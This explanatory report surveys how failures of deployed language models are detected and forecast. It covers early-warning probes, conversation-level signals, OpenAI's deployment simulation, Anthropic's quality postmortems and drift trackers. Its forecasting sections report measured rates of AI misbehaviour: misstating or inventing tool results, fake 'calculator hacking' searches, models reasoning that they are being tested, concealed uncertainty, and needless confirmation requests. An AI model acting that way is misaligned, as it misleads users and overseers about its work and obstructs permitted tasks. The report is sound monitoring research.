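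Forecasts also cause false alarms. If the agent's true rate were steady at 15%, the line's four-week forecast would exceed 20% in about 12% of eight-week records, and a manager who refitted the line every week would have more chances of a false alarm. She could wait until the lower end of the forecast's interval crosses the limit, but after week 8 the line's interval for week 12 starts at 14%, so she would get no alarm. As with CUSUM, she can simulate stable records and choose the alarm level that gives an acceptable number of false alarms.

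### PREWARN: good classifiers that fire too late

In *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (November 2026), De Negri, Sartori and colleagues introduced PREWARN, a procedure for testing whether monitors of language models fire before a failure begins. They applied it to repetition loops, in which a model repeats a pattern until it reaches its length limit. The onset of the failure is the first token of the first loop.

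The researchers sampled ten responses to each of 3,630 prompts from three models: Apertus-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Claude Sonnet 5 marked where each loop began, and human reviewers checked its labels for the test responses. The researchers then set each monitor's threshold so that at most 5% of healthy responses in a separate validation set triggered an alarm.

Researchers usually compare such monitors by AUROC, the chance that a failing response gets a higher score than a healthy one. The table gives results for Apertus.

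| Monitor | AUROC | First alarm before onset | Median first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fires only at the length limit | 0.999 | 0% | 3,276 tokens after |
| Model's confidence in recent tokens | 0.997 | 11% | 536 tokens after |
| Share of recent tokens that repeat | 0.998 | 27% | 230 tokens after |
| Probe of the model's activations | 0.999 | 66% | 172 tokens before |
| Probe with extra trained layers | 0.998 | 72% | 232 tokens before |

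The five monitors have almost the same AUROC, but the first is useless for prevention because it raises an alarm only after the loop has used up all the available space. AUROC depends only on the highest score in each response, wherever that score occurs. De Negri and colleagues demonstrated this by rearranging the scores of three probes, which are small classifiers that read the model's internal activations. The AUROC stayed the same, but about 95% of first alarms came before the onset when they scattered alarms at random through each response, compared with 1% or 2% when they kept only the highest score.

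Medicine has had a similar problem. De Negri and colleagues cite a study of the Epic Sepsis Model, a hospital warning system. The model's AUROC was 0.87 over all predictions, but 0.62 on those made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. It was 0.47, no better than chance, on those made before doctors had begun to act on a suspected infection.

The probes did not give early warnings on every model. On Llama, the simple probe fired before the onset in 59% of failing responses, with a median lead of 137 tokens. On Mistral, it did so in only 26%, and the median alarm came 108 tokens after the onset. It also fired before the onset less often on kinds of prompt that were absent from its training, in 20% of failing responses on Llama and 12% on Mistral. Part of its success may come from response length, since loops on Apertus and Llama usually began after the point where healthy responses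 had ended.

False alarms can also outnumber correct warnings despite the 5% limit, because few responses fail. Only 116 of about 3,600 Apertus test responses contained a loop. The simple probe gave an early warning for about 76 of these and a false alarm on nearly 200 healthy responses. That many false alarms may be acceptable if an alarm only makes the model try again, but not if a person has to investigate each one.

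### Long conversations that fail without warning

PREWARN's probes need access to a model's activations, which most customers of a commercial model do not have. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, November 2026) tested signals that an operator can compute from the replies alone. The two main signals were coherence, the absence of contradictions between successive steps of a reply, and stability, the similarity of several replies to the same question. A third, consistency, measured how often repeated answers agreed.

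The first of two experiments used 48 mathematics problems that a user revealed piece by piece over four to nine turns. Each model attempted them with and without its own earlier replies in view. Keeping the replies lowered the share of correct final answers from 90% to 69% for GPT-4o-mini and from 35% to 6% for Mistral-7B. Llama-4 Scout's share fell from 96% to 85%, but this drop was not statistically significant. None of the three signals, measured before the last turn, predicted which problems would end in failure.

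In the second experiment, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B had to keep track of something that changed, such as a budget or the stock in several warehouses, over conversations of 100 turns. Each model had 30 conversations, and the correct answer was known exactly at every turn. Accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20, even when the questions did not get harder. When the model saw a correct summary of the current state instead of the conversation, its accuracy over turns 21 to 100 was between 65% and 71%.

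The signals barely reflected the collapse in accuracy. For GPT-4o-mini, the only model with complete data on every signal, accuracy fell from 61% in the first five turns to 8% in the last twenty. Coherence fell slightly, from 0.54 to 0.47, and stability rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Consistency fell from 0.79 to 0.64, but mostly after accuracy had already collapsed. Şenol's explanation is that a model that has adopted a wrong budget figure can keep reasoning from it coherently and repeatably, so its replies become more alike even as its accuracy falls.

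Şenol then asked whether any signal could pass three early-detection tests, and none did:

- **The initial collapse.** Accuracy fell within the first 20 turns, before a detector could learn what normal behaviour looked like.
- **Planned changes in difficulty.** Using the correct summaries removed the collapse, so only the planned changes remained. CUSUM on accuracy itself detected 6 of 18 changed conversations for Llama-3 and 1 of 18 for Gemma within 33 turns. A rule based on coherence detected 11 and 16, but it also fired in 6 and 3 of the 12 conversations where difficulty never changed.
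- **Firing before accuracy.** In a later analysis, coherence gave an alarm before accuracy did in 3 of the 5 GPT-4o-mini conversations where both gave one. For Llama-3 it came first in 0 of 2, and for Gemma in 1 of 7.

The detector's design caused part of the failure in the second test. It averaged 20 turns and then ignored its first 20 averages, so it could not fire before turn 40, although some of the changes came at turn 34. Şenol's later analysis used a CUSUM without this restriction. For each model, it detected changes in accuracy in 13 to 15 of the 18 conversations and changes in coherence in only 5 to 8. On accuracy, it also fired in 3 of the 12 unchanged Llama-3 conversations. The better detector therefore helped much more with accuracy, which an operator can measure only by knowing the right answers, than with coherence, which can be measured without them.

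A single conversation also contains too few trials. Suppose a monitor averages the last W turns across m conversations. To detect a drop in accuracy 80% of the time with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the drop must be at least about

(1.645 σ₀ + 0.842 σ₁)/√(mW)

where σ₀ and σ₁ are the standard deviations of a single outcome before and after the drop. If accuracy starts at 80% and W is 20, the smallest detectable drop is 24 percentage points for one conversation, 10 for six and 5 for eighteen. Allowing for a check at every turn from 34 to 100 raises these to 38, 15 and 9 points. The planned changes lowered accuracy by only 10 to 30 points.

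Pooling six conversations at a time let CUSUM detect every type of planned change for both Llama-3 and Gemma. Şenol had only four pooled records without a change, two for each model, and one of them gave a false alarm. Even two records with no false alarms would be compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 78%. An operator with thousands of conversations a day could measure that rate much more precisely, but would still need correct answers for some of them.

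## Forecasts of language model misbehaviour checked after release

Alarm rules only work on a system already in use. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI used the old model's conversations to forecast a new model's failure rates before its release, a method they call deployment simulation.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

The method has five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
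2. Have the candidate model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit over the new replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Fix a grading prompt for each kind on the list, grade the replies, and take the share of bad ones as the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on the new model's real conversations and compare the rates.

The forecaster keeps the users' messages from real conversations and has the candidate model write new replies. The forecaster uses the observed rate of misbehaviour as the forecast, without fitting a curve. If 20 of 100,000 new replies contain hateful content, the forecast is 20 per 100,000. This assumes that people will keep asking for roughly the same things and that the replay works like the real product. Real conversations give the candidate few hints that it is being tested.

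The candidate model writes only one reply per conversation, and the old model wrote the earlier replies, so the method can't capture how users would adapt to the candidate over several turns. Williams and colleagues tried simulating more turns in preliminary experiments and saw no meaningful improvement.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026, with roughly 200,000 each for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 for GPT-5.4. All four were "Thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer. The graders looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, of which 11 were disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and nine were misaligned actions, such as inventing the results of a tool. The sample left out enterprise customers, developers using the API, temporary chats, conversations with attached files,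 and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data, so the forecasts apply most directly to the remaining traffic.

OpenAI ran the study on its own models and private data, and GPT-5 Thinking did the grading. Using the same graders before and after release makes the two rates comparable, but both can still be wrong. If a grader misses half of all cases both times, the forecast can match the measured rate exactly while the true rate is twice as high.

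### How blind the GPT-5.4 forecast was

Williams and colleagues made their forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively. GPT-5.4 was a stronger test because they publicly registered their predictions on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new predictions on 20 April, several weeks after the release. The main analysis uses these later predictions, which were still blind to the results because nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until 21 April.

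The team compared the simulation with two other forecasting methods. The first was persistence, which used GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast. The second used a fitted line to convert results from Challenging Prompts, OpenAI's usual safety test, into expected rates for nine kinds of disallowed content. Challenging Prompts consists of real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. The table gives the p-value from testing whether the simulation was more accurate than each method.

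| Stage | Against persistence | Against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of 6 March | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Forecasts of 20 April | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After corrections, with the outcomes known | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The corrections fixed two mistakes. Someone had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made persistence look much worse than it was. The estimates from Challenging Prompts also contained an error. Both corrections favoured the competing methods, and Williams and colleagues published all three stages. They say that the final result against Challenging Prompts should not count as confirmatory, although its p-value is below 0.05, because they changed the analysis after seeing the outcomes. No stage clearly supports the simulation over persistence, including the March forecasts, which were the only ones a developer could have used on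 release day.

### What the forecasts got right and wrong

Forecast and realised rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, across 60 combinations of misbehaviour and release. Forty of those combinations come from the retrospective forecasts. The correlation also makes the forecasts look better than they are, because some misbehaviours are always far more common than others. GPT-5.4 fabricated facts about 150 times as often as it reasoned that it was being tested, and any forecast that gets such differences roughly right will correlate well with the outcomes. For the published GPT-5.4 rates alone, the correlation is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for persistence.

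The table below shows some of the best and worst GPT-5.4 forecasts, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 rate (persistence) | Simulation | GPT-5.4 rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
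| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation's forecast for false claims about tools was within 5% of the true rate, which had tripled since GPT-5.2. But it predicted that calculator hacking, the fake searches that first appeared with GPT-5.1, would nearly disappear. The rate tripled instead, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues accept that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

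*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI's announcement of the study, reports a median error of 1.5 times across all the releases, with the largest errors roughly ten times bigger. For GPT-5.4, however, a persistence forecast also had a median error of about 1.5 times, based on the published rates.

The formal comparison with persistence depends heavily on a few categories. It uses the log score, which penalises errors about common misbehaviours more heavily. The simulation's forecast for fabricated facts was too low by a factor of 2.5, which lowered its score more than the 21-fold error on calculator hacking did. Fabricated facts and false claims about tools account for about four fifths of the total difference between the methods, counting gains and losses alike. Without fabricated facts, the simulation would have had the better average. The p-value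 of 0.66 therefore doesn't support the claim that the simulation has an advantage over persistence, but it is only weak evidence that the simulation has none.

Williams and colleagues emphasize the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and the simulation was closer than persistence in 8 of them. This comparison favours the simulation, because persistence forecasts no change and so was off by at least that factor in all 11. Selecting categories by the simulation's errors reverses the result, with persistence closer in 6 of the 9 categories where the simulation was off by a factor of 1.5 or more. Before release, a developer knows only which rates the simulation forecasts will change. It forecast a change from the GPT-5.2 rate by a factor of at least 1.5 in 8 categories, and was closer than persistence in only 4 of them.

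### Predicting the direction of change

A developer may care less about the exact rate of a misbehaviour than about whether it will become more common. Persistence predicts no change, so this comparison uses Challenging Prompts instead, across nine kinds of disallowed content and three releases. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 20 of the 27 cases, and Challenging Prompts did so in 16. In the 13 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was right 12 times and Challenging Prompts 7 times.

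That last result is the source of the study's most quoted number, 92%. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail before launch* says in its summary that the simulation predicted error trends correctly 92% of the time, but omits that this figure covers only large changes. Only 4 of the 13 cases involve GPT-5.4, the one model with blinded forecasts. Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were ties on extremism, where that test found no failures in any model and so couldn't predict a direction. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and Challenging Prompts in 7. Over all 20 categories, including the misaligned actions, the simulation predicted 84% of the large changes correctly.

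The audit for new kinds of misbehaviour has less evidence behind it. Williams and colleagues say that it would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release, but they ran it afterwards. For GPT-5.4 they predicted that no new misaligned behaviour would occur at a rate of about 3 per 100,000 or more, and the audit of real conversations found none. At that rate, 700,000 conversations would contain about 20 cases, and the prediction assumes that the audit never misses a behaviour that appears at least ten times. The support for that assumption is a single, fairly common behaviour. (OpenAI does not expect the method to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages.)

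### Where the errors came from

A forecast could fail because users changed what they asked for, or because the replay differed from the real product. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues ran another simulation after the release, in which GPT-5.4 replayed its own real conversations instead of GPT-5.2's. Because the users' messages now came from the period being forecast, any remaining gap between simulated and real rates had to come from the replay.

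Suppose a misbehaviour actually occurs 40 times per 100,000. The rate is 10 when the model replays its own conversations and 20 when it replays its predecessor's. Replay reduces the rate to a quarter of its true value, and using the older conversations then doubles it, so the published forecast of 20 is half the true rate. Because these errors partly cancel, a good forecast does not prove that the simulation is faithful.

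In the GPT-5.4 study, the unfaithful replay caused most of the largest errors, including most of the error on calculator hacking. With a perfect replay, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the replay was unfaithful mainly because the software they used to generate replies differed from the software that serves ChatGPT, and they say they have since fixed this. Errors from the replay are preferable to errors from changes in user behaviour, because a developer can improve the replay but can't control how users behave.

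An unfaithful replay also helps to explain why persistence won when rates barely changed. The simulated rate of harassment was too low for GPT-5.4, but it had been too low for GPT-5.2 as well, at 37.6 against a real rate of 56.0. A forecaster can try to cancel a constant bias of this sort by using the simulation only for the change between models:

56.0 × 36.5/37.6 = 54.4

The corrected forecast is much closer to the actual rate of 63.4 than the raw forecast of 36.5. But the correction does not always help. For non-violent wrongdoing, where the actual rate was 11.4, it lowers the forecast from 12.0 to about 8.

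Replay is hardest when the model acts on things outside the conversation. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, and a developer can't safely let an unreleased model repeat them on live systems. Williams and colleagues instead had a second language model simulate the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. A third model then tried to pick the real ending from a pair, one real and one simulated. It chose the simulated ending only 11.6% of the time at first, but 49.5% of the time, about what guessing would give, once the tool simulator could consult the original run, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only versions of network services.

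That is a good result, but GPT-5.4 was both the judge and the simulator, and the researchers had tuned both prompts over eight rounds. A stronger judge might still detect the difference. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own coding tasks, its misbehaviour rates were close to the real ones. The simulation also predicted that GPT-5.5 would be more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories, but the study does not compare those predictions with GPT-5.5's real rates.

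### Recent conversations or many conversations

Choosing which old conversations to replay is another case of the window problem, but here a long window also covers more kinds of request. Williams and colleagues chose long windows. The GPT-5.2 conversations ran from 11 December to 31 January and the GPT-5.4 outcomes came from 12 to 26 March, so even the newest of the old conversations was about six weeks old when the GPT-5.4 period began.

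They later concluded that recent data might have been better, because the median category's rate had changed more within a deployment than between models. If users' requests cause those changes, conversations from the last week before release should resemble the new model's traffic more closely than conversations from two months earlier. Above the 75th percentile of changes, however, those between models were larger, so a new release still produced the most extreme ones.

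OpenAI's edits to the system prompt and other adjustments during a deployment confound comparisons between weeks. If such an edit caused a rate to fall in week five, users' messages from week six are no better a guide than those from week two. The developer should then replay messages from any week under the prompt that the new model will have at launch. Chance probably also contributes to the weekly changes. GPT-5.2's 200,000 conversations amount to about 27,000 a week, so a misbehaviour with a rate of 10 per 100,000 would appear about three times a week.

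Persistence might also improve with more recent data. The version in the study used GPT-5.2's rate over the whole sampling period. If rates drift within a deployment, the rate in the final weeks would have been a stronger baseline.

### What outsiders can do with public conversations

OpenAI's logs are private, so nobody outside the company can repeat the main study. Williams and colleagues therefore tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations. Its creators gathered them in 2023 and 2024 by offering free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to share their chats. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each wrote new final replies for 100,000 of these conversations.

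Forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's own recent conversations. They were also right about which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. That is modest, but outsiders can't use persistence because they don't know the previous model's rates, and without WildChat they would have very little basis for a forecast.

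*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models and 19 categories of misbehaviour. The predicted rates had a correlation of 0.65 with the real rates, and 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Given public WildChat conversations, GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at close to its real rate, although this behaviour did not exist when people wrote those conversations. Errors were about 37 times as large for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely connected with agents' work as for the other categories. This is unsurprising, because about two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting.

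Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning either. When Williams and colleagues hid this reasoning from the grader, the average error for misaligned actions rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, but the difference was not statistically significant. The increase was larger in some categories. Sheahan and Carroll found that errors about concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, presumably because a grader needs the reasoning to see that the model had doubts.

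Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies. GPT-5.4 reviewed the models' replies to 10,000 prompts and flagged any it judged misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented conversations, and the WildChat and Petri rankings of those models almost matched (a rank correlation of 0.97). Sheahan and Carroll warn that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI models. Switching the judge to o3 hardly changed the order, but o3 is also an OpenAI model. They also couldn't check the ranking against the other companies' real misbehaviour rates, which are private, as OpenAI's are. An auditor who makes her own WildChat forecasts can't check them either, because only the developer can score them.

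### Later forecasts and outside checks

No independent team appears to have replicated the rate forecasts, and they have received little detailed criticism. The closest outside work is *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), which describes how the digital bank Nubank simulates customer conversations before it changes its service agents. A batch of 100 simulated conversations takes less than ten minutes, and the simulations caught failed tool calls and a faulty server configuration. Nubank uses them to find faults and narrow down its options, then uses live tests to decide whether to deploy. It doesn't forecast failure rates, so its experience supports using simulation to find bugs but provides little evidence about the accuracy of OpenAI's forecasts.

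OpenAI used the method again in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document published with that model in July. The company replayed GPT-5.5 conversations with GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, and compared one simulation with another to remove constant biases, much as in the harassment example. It forecast that disallowed sexual content would rise by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and that disallowed responses about mental health would fall by a similar proportion. No other change was statistically significant. When GPT-5.5 replayed its own conversations, the median error was a factor of 1.2, which suggests a more faithful replay. But this check covered only disallowed content, whereas the worst GPT-5.4 error was in a misaligned action that depended on a tool.

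The same document says OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation too much to compare the old estimates with the new measurements. OpenAI promised to prioritise such checks in future. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports another simulation, in which GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. The card's section on model safety gives no forecast of misbehaviour rates in ChatGPT and does not compare July's predictions for GPT-5.6 Sol with what happened after release.

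## What records of deployed models show about unannounced changes

OpenAI could trace many of its forecasting errors because it knew which model, prompt and software had produced each reply. The manager of the refund agent rents a model from another company and knows none of this. If her failure rate rises from 5% to 7%, the vendor may have changed something, her customers may be sending different requests, or the rise may be due to chance. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published two detailed accounts of periods when its products got worse for some users. Both times it took the company weeks to find the causes, even though it could inspect its own code and servers.

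### Three bugs in August and September 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes a drop in the quality of Claude's responses to three faults in the software that runs it. It also says the company never lowers a model's quality because of demand, time of day or server load.

| Fault | Introduced | Corrected | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August | From 4 September, on all platforms by 18 September | Sonnet 4 |
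| Corrupted output | 25 August | 28 August for Opus, 2 September for Sonnet | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 |
| Faulty choice of the next token | 25 or 26 August | 4 September for Haiku, 12 September for Opus | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 |

The routing fault sent some requests to servers set up for an upcoming version of Sonnet 4 that could read much longer texts. At first it affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers increased the misrouting, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of requests were misrouted. The fault was much rarer for customers who reached the model through other companies, peaking at 0.18% of requests on Amazon's platform and staying below 0.0004% on Google's.

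About 30% of active users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message misrouted in that period. Even a low error rate can affect that many people. If each request independently had a 0.8% chance of being misrouted, a user who sent 45 requests would have a 30% chance of at least one error. In fact, a user whose request had gone to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again with the next one, so some users got a run of bad replies while others got none.

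The output fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious syntax errors into code. The fault in choosing tokens was harder to find. Anthropic's shortcut for finding the most probable next tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results. A patch from December 2024 had hidden these errors, but engineers removed it in August because they thought they had fixed the underlying problem. The same prompt could then work on one request and fail on the next, and the behaviour changed when engineers switched on their debugging tools.

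Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback and did not open an investigation until late in the month. *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, by the programmer Willison, quotes an early public notice of 56.5 hours of worse output from Opus 4.1. Willison found the notice notable because complaints that a model has become worse often turn out to be unfounded.

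Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and partly because the evaluations were noisy. If 16% of requests are misrouted and each of those is 10 percentage points more likely to fail, the overall failure rate rises by 1.6 points, which is less than the standard error of a 500-question test at 80% accuracy. Privacy rules also limited which conversations the company's engineers could read. Anthropic has since promised to run evaluations continuously on its production systems, where test requests can be misrouted like any others.

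### Three product changes in March and April 2026

*An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (Anthropic, April 2026) covers Claude Code and two related products. The API, which other companies' programs use to call the models, was not affected.

| Change | In force | Users affected |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Those who kept the default |
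| Earlier reasoning deleted from idle sessions | 26 March to 10 April | Those who returned to a session after more than an hour |
| Instruction to write shorter replies | 16 to 20 April | Claude Code users generally |

The first two changes affected Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, and the third also affected the new Opus 4.7. Anthropic lowered the effort setting deliberately and explained the change in a message in the product. In internal tests, the lower setting had given slightly worse results and much shorter waits. Most users kept the new default, but enough users complained that Anthropic reversed it.

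Claude's earlier reasoning was meant to be deleted once, when a user came back to an idle session. A bug repeated the deletion on every later turn, so Claude kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. The change had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce, and the engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. A tester who starts a new session for every task would never have encountered the bug, but Willison (2026) had 11 idle sessions open when he read the explanation, and estimated that he spent more time in old sessions than in new ones.

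The length instruction limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final reply, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had found no harm. Engineers later removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus models. By then nearly seven weeks had passed since the first change.

### Why overlapping changes look like noise

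Anthropic explains that each change "affected a different slice of traffic on a different schedule". The table below illustrates this with the real dates and invented numbers. In this example, lower effort reduces the success rate by 3 points, the idle-session bug by 15 and the length instruction by 3. Of the users, 20% choose high effort and never leave a session idle, 60% keep the default effort and never leave one idle, and 20% keep the default and always return to idle sessions.

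| Dates | High effort | Default effort | Default, idle sessions | All users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 25 March | 0 | −3 | −3 | −2.4 |
| 26 March to 6 April | 0 | −3 | −18 | −5.4 |
| 7 to 9 April | 0 | 0 | −15 | −3.0 |
| 10 to 15 April | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 to 19 April | −3 | −3 | −3 | −3.0 |

The average falls twice, rises twice and then falls again, with no lasting change for an alarm rule to detect. In early April, one group of users would correctly report a disaster, while another would correctly report that nothing had happened.

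If the operator recorded idle sessions separately, the 15-point loss would be easy to see in a few hundred trials. But she would have to think of separating them before she knew about the bug. If she tries fifty ways of dividing the record afterwards, two or three will probably look significant at the 5% level by chance alone.

### The same name for a different system

All these changes took place under unchanged model names. A customer who asks for Opus 4.6 in Claude Code gets a combination of the model's weights, a system prompt, an effort setting, rules for what stays in the conversation, and the servers and software that generate the text. The name identifies only the weights, and sometimes not even those, because providers can point some API names at updated versions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports two tests of ChatGPT-5, two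 months apart, through one such name. Between the tests, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) looked for unannounced changes at 189 endpoints, the addresses at which providers offer particular models. The researchers sent requests to the endpoints every hour for more than four months, recorded the probability that the model gave to a single token, and looked for shifts larger than the recent fluctuations. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or about 15% of the total. All but three of the suspected changes involved models whose weights anyone can download, where a customer might expect the most stability. Two of the providers said they could not share details, and one added that it makes changes regularly.

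The method costs about 14 cents a year, against 146 dollars or more for the alternatives in the comparison, but it requires token probabilities, which many providers don't reveal. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) avoids that requirement by searching for prompts on which two outputs are almost equally likely, so that a tiny change in the model can alter how often each one appears. Such tests are far more sensitive to changes than a count of successes and failures. However, they don't show whether the answers got better or worse, because a harmless software update can also shift the probabilities.

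The test can also change while the system stays the same. UK Government BEIS's *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* gives each evaluation task a version number that goes up whenever an edit makes old and new scores incomparable, to avoid mistaking the edit's effect for progress in a model. Epoch AI says bugs and instabilities at API providers are the biggest source of errors in its field, especially for new models.

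### MarginLab's daily test of Claude Code

MarginLab, which says it has no ties to the AI developers, built a public tracker in response to the 2025 postmortem. Every day it runs Claude Code on 50 tasks from SWE-Bench-Pro, a benchmark of software engineering problems, and records how many it solves. According to MarginLab's description of its method, given by the pseudonymous poster qwesr123 in *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro*, the tasks are a "curated, contamination-resistant subset" of the benchmark, and the tracker always uses the latest Claude Code release and the best current model. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* reports that the tracker treats each task as an independent pass-or-fail trial and calculates 95% intervals for the daily, weekly and monthly pass rates.

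In late January 2026 the tracker showed a pass rate of about 54% over the past month, against a baseline of 58%, and labelled the fall statistically significant. For n independent trials at 58%, the 95% margin is

1.96 × √(0.58 × 0.42/n)

| Period | Trials | Margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 50 | 13.7 |
| Week | 350 | 5.2 |
| Month | 1,500 | 2.5 |

A fall of 4 points on a single day is two tasks out of 50, which is almost no evidence of a real change. Over a week, a fall of that size is still within the margin of error. Over a month it exceeds the margin, provided that 58% was the true starting rate. If MarginLab had measured the baseline on another 1,500 trials, the margin for the difference would be 3.5 points and the fall would still be significant, but with a baseline from one week of 350 trials, the margin would be 5.7 points, which is larger than the fall.

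A co-author of the original SWE-bench objected that 50 tasks once a day were too few, and recommended running 300 tasks five or ten times each. That would give 1,500 to 3,000 trials a day, enough to reach in one day the precision that 50 trials a day reach in a month. MarginLab put the cost of its 50 daily tasks at 100 to 150 dollars at API prices, so 1,500 trials would cost 3,000 to 4,500 dollars a day. The developers agreed that the daily figures were of little use.

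The objection that the same tasks are repeated is more complicated, because repetition helps show whether Claude Code has changed on these 50 tasks but is much less useful for showing whether it has got worse at programming. Suppose it always solves 40% of the tasks, never solves 24%, and solves the remaining 36% half the time. The average is 58%, but only the uncertain tasks add noise from day to day, so the monthly margin falls from 2.5 to 1.5 points. However, two tasks going from always solved to never solved would produce the whole four-point fall, and another month of the same tasks would confirm that fall without showing whether Claude Code had got worse at other programming tasks.

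The trials may not be independent, because an overloaded server or a new release can affect all 50 tasks for a day or a week. If such disturbances typically move the pass rate by 3 points and last a week each, the monthly margin rises to about 3.8 points, nearly the size of the reported fall. The test machine can also affect the score. When Anthropic ran 227 SWE-bench problems ten times each, the score was 1.54 points higher with five times the memory.

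Some of MarginLab's tasks may be broken. LayerLens' *What a benchmark score actually measures* reports that OpenAI audited SWE-bench Pro in July 2026. An automated check flagged 27% of its 730 tasks as defective, and human reviewers flagged 34%. A task that no correct solution can pass will never show a decline. MarginLab's selection may have removed some of these tasks, but any that remain make a real decline in performance look smaller.

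A member of the Claude Code team said in response to the January report that a fault had entered the product on 26 January and the team had removed it on 28 January. This can't explain the whole 4-point fall in the 30-day average, because a two-day fault would have to lower the pass rate by 60 points on both days, and the rate was only 58% to begin with. The rest could be chance, an undisclosed change or a difference in the testing conditions.

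On 6 April 2026, the reduced effort setting and the idle-session bug were both in force, but StanAngeloff noted in *Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with the Feb updates* that the tracker's status was "Nominal". A test that works straight through its tasks leaves no session idle for an hour, so it would not trigger the bug. A slight loss from lower effort could easily fall within a margin of 2.5 points. The tracker's token and tool-call counts might have been more informative, since less reasoning should produce fewer tokens even when the task still succeeds.

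### The 2023 dispute over ChatGPT

Even a large and certain change in a score does not always mean a loss of ability. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime from composite numbers fell from 84% to 51%, and its code contained more formatting mistakes. Many people took the study as proof that OpenAI had made the model worse.

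*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* criticised an early version of the study, in which all 500 numbers were prime. It added 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always "composite". Neither version usually did the calculation. On a test made up only of primes, this switch looks like a collapse in accuracy. The study's coding test checked whether the whole reply would run as a program, not whether the code was correct. The June version often failed because it added text around its code.

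The critics concluded that the model's behaviour had changed, but found no evidence that it had lost a capability. They did not think this would comfort anyone whose product had stopped working. If the refund agent starts to write "Approved." where the payment system accepts only "approved", every payment fails, even though the agent's judgement is as good as before. A manager can find out what broke by scoring the decision and the format separately.

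### From a change to its cause

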